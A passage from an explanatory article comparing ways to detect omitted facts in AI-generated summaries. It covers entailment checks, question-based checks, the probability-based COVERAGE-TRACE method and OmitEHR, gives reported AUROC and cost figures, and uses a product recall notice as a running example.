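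For Summary B's eight facts and the notice's ten, this is 250. For a document with 100 relevant facts, it is 11,500. A developer who needs only a coverage score could test each source fact once against the whole summary, which would take 10 comparisons for the notice and 100 for the larger document. This would also keep the summary's facts in context, but each source fact would still be tested out of context.

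The question method had fewer problems with context, but it often missed relevant facts because none of its questions covered them, and it produced duplicates. In one example, the query was whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022, and the method also generated a question about Windows 11. The direct method made the fewest errors overall, but in long passages it sometimes failed to recognise the same fact in different words.

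The methods' scores aren't interchangeable either. When Dejl and colleagues scored answers to 500 questions from a Reddit forum, the same model's answers averaged 0.71 with the question method and 0.83 with the direct one. They suggest the question method gave lower scores because its questions covered more of the small details.

### Changing a fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, the method by Karkehabadi and colleagues, looks for omissions without asking a question or testing a statement. It changes one fact in the source and measures whether the unchanged summary becomes less likely. A language model assigns a probability to each token of the summary, given the source and the earlier tokens. The effect of the change is:

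effect = average log-probability per token with the original source − average log-probability per token with the changed source

Suppose someone changes "L47" in the recall notice to "L52". Summary B mentions L47, so it should become less likely and the effect should be clearly positive. Summary C doesn't mention the batch, so the effect should be close to zero, which indicates an omission. The method averages the effects of up to three replacements so that the result depends less on any one of them.

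Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The summaries in each pair were identical except that one stated a fact and the other omitted it or made it vague, for example by replacing "six years" with "several years". The table gives the AUROC for telling the two kinds of summary apart, with the range over four models.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Up to three replacements | 0.764 to 0.825 |
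| One replacement | 0.713 to 0.779 |
| Deleting the fact from the source | 0.731 to 0.787 |
| Reversed entailment check | 0.640 |
| Replacements meant for other examples | 0.533 to 0.553 |
| One replacement, corrected for paraphrase | 0.591 to 0.624 |

The low result with replacements from other examples shows that the method responds to the chosen fact rather than to any change. The last row shows the method's main weakness, which is that rewording a fact without changing its meaning also makes the summary less likely, because the summary no longer matches the source's wording. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted this effect, the method's advantage over entailment disappeared. Four pairs had no usable paraphrase, so the corrected figures come from 76 pairs.

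In one case, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source correctly identified the summary that stated the fact, but changing it to "straightforward" affected the other summary more. The method is therefore least reliable for summaries that heavily reword their source.

COVERAGE-TRACE worked best on quantities, with an AUROC of 0.888 on 20 examples with one replacement, compared with 0.719 on 24 reasons for decisions. It needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It would probably also mistake an alteration for an omission. If someone replaced 12,000 in the notice with 9,000, Summary B's "20,000" wouldn't necessarily become less likely, so the number would look omitted rather than altered.

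The comparison didn't include a strong language-model judge or any established question-based metrics. The entailment result is still a useful warning, because 0.640 is a weak score for a test in which the important fact was already known.

### Learning which facts matter

All these methods need a list of important facts, and a long medical record can contain thousands of sentences. OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues, uses a model trained on clinicians' past summaries to predict which sentences in a new record a clinician would include, and keeps the 100 highest-scoring sentences. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, which amounts to a reversed entailment check.

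For comparison, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the importance of every sentence and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Two clinicians judged each version's ten highest-ranked possible omissions for the 25 hospital stays mentioned earlier.

| Result per summary | OmitEHR | Importance rated by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

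Both versions used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check coverage, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of facts. Better selection nearly doubled the number of useful warnings, which suggests that selection can matter as much as the choice between questions and entailment. OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. Using a language model for both steps cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much.

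The study measured how many of OmitEHR's warnings were correct, but not how many omissions it missed. The two clinicians saw a short explanation from a language model with each possible omission, which may have influenced their judgments. They also often disagreed. At least one confirmed 141 of the 250 warnings, but both confirmed only 71.

The coverage check is also lenient. It has a middle category for sentences that support a claim in the summary but add a value, time or method, and OmitEHR doesn't report these as omissions. In the recall example, "Only bottles from batch L47 are faulty" supports Summary C's claim about faulty bottles and adds the batch. OmitEHR might therefore not report the missing batch, which is the omission that matters most to a parent.

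### Cost, context and explanations

| | Entailment check | Question check | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | low with a small model, high if a language model tests every pair of facts | several model calls per summary | one call that includes the whole source |
| Result for Summary B's number | no support for "20,000 bottles" | 12,000 in the notice, 20,000 in the summary | depends on the instructions |
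| Facts spread over several sentences | weak if the program tests single sentences or facts | better, because the reader model has the whole text | better, because the model has both texts |
| Typical errors | covered facts marked as missing, pronouns without context | no question about a fact, duplicate questions, errors copied into questions | missed facts, results that vary with the model |

In 2021, the entailment check SummaC processed 433 news articles per minute on one graphics card, while the question checks QuestEval and FEQA processed 23 and 34. An entailment model that compared whole texts processed 6,200. Entailment models are also faster than large language models. HallDetect's entailment model has 435 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the language models that extract the claims. But it may need up to 248 tests to check Summary B's eight facts, and Oukelmoun and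 colleagues didn't measure how long the tests take.

Some facts follow only from several sentences together. Summary B gives the recall date as 3 March and the refund deadline as 30 April, so buyers have 58 days to claim. If the notice stated the 58 days directly, a check that compared this fact with one sentence of Summary B at a time would report an omission. Given the whole summary, a reader model could work out the answer, and an entailment model might too, but entailment models have had little training on texts of that length.

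Long sources are a problem for both methods. In *TRUE*, two entailment checks (the large entailment model and SummaC) and the question-based Q² all did worse when the source had more than 200 tokens. The large entailment model and Q² still had an AUROC above 0.825 on sources with more than 500 tokens. HallDetect divides every source into at most 16 parts, so the smallest passage from a 30,000-word report would have nearly 1,900 words. Using the summary as the premise keeps the premise short, but a long source still contains more facts to test.

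Splitting a text can create errors as well as reduce them. HallDetect's main problem was that splitting separated pronouns from the nouns they referred to, which caused the entailment model to flag contradictions that weren't there. In the recall example, "They contain twice the dose" could refer to all of Tilbrook's bottles or only to those in batch L47. Question checks have a similar problem when a question is too vague.

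An entailment check can identify which statement failed, and HallDetect also returns the passage that contradicts it. A question check gives both the summary's version of the fact and the source's. Even rough explanations can help. Kryściński and colleagues built a version of FactCC that highlights the suspected error and the relevant part of the article. With the highlights, people checked sentences 21% faster, and agreement between them rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

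For recurring documents, a fixed statement can replace a fixed question. A developer could fill in "Only bottles from batch ___ are faulty" from each notice and test it against the summary. This takes one call to a small model and would catch Summary C's omission. The developer should first test the model on summaries that name the batch in different words, because a model that rejects correct paraphrases would raise a false alarm every week.
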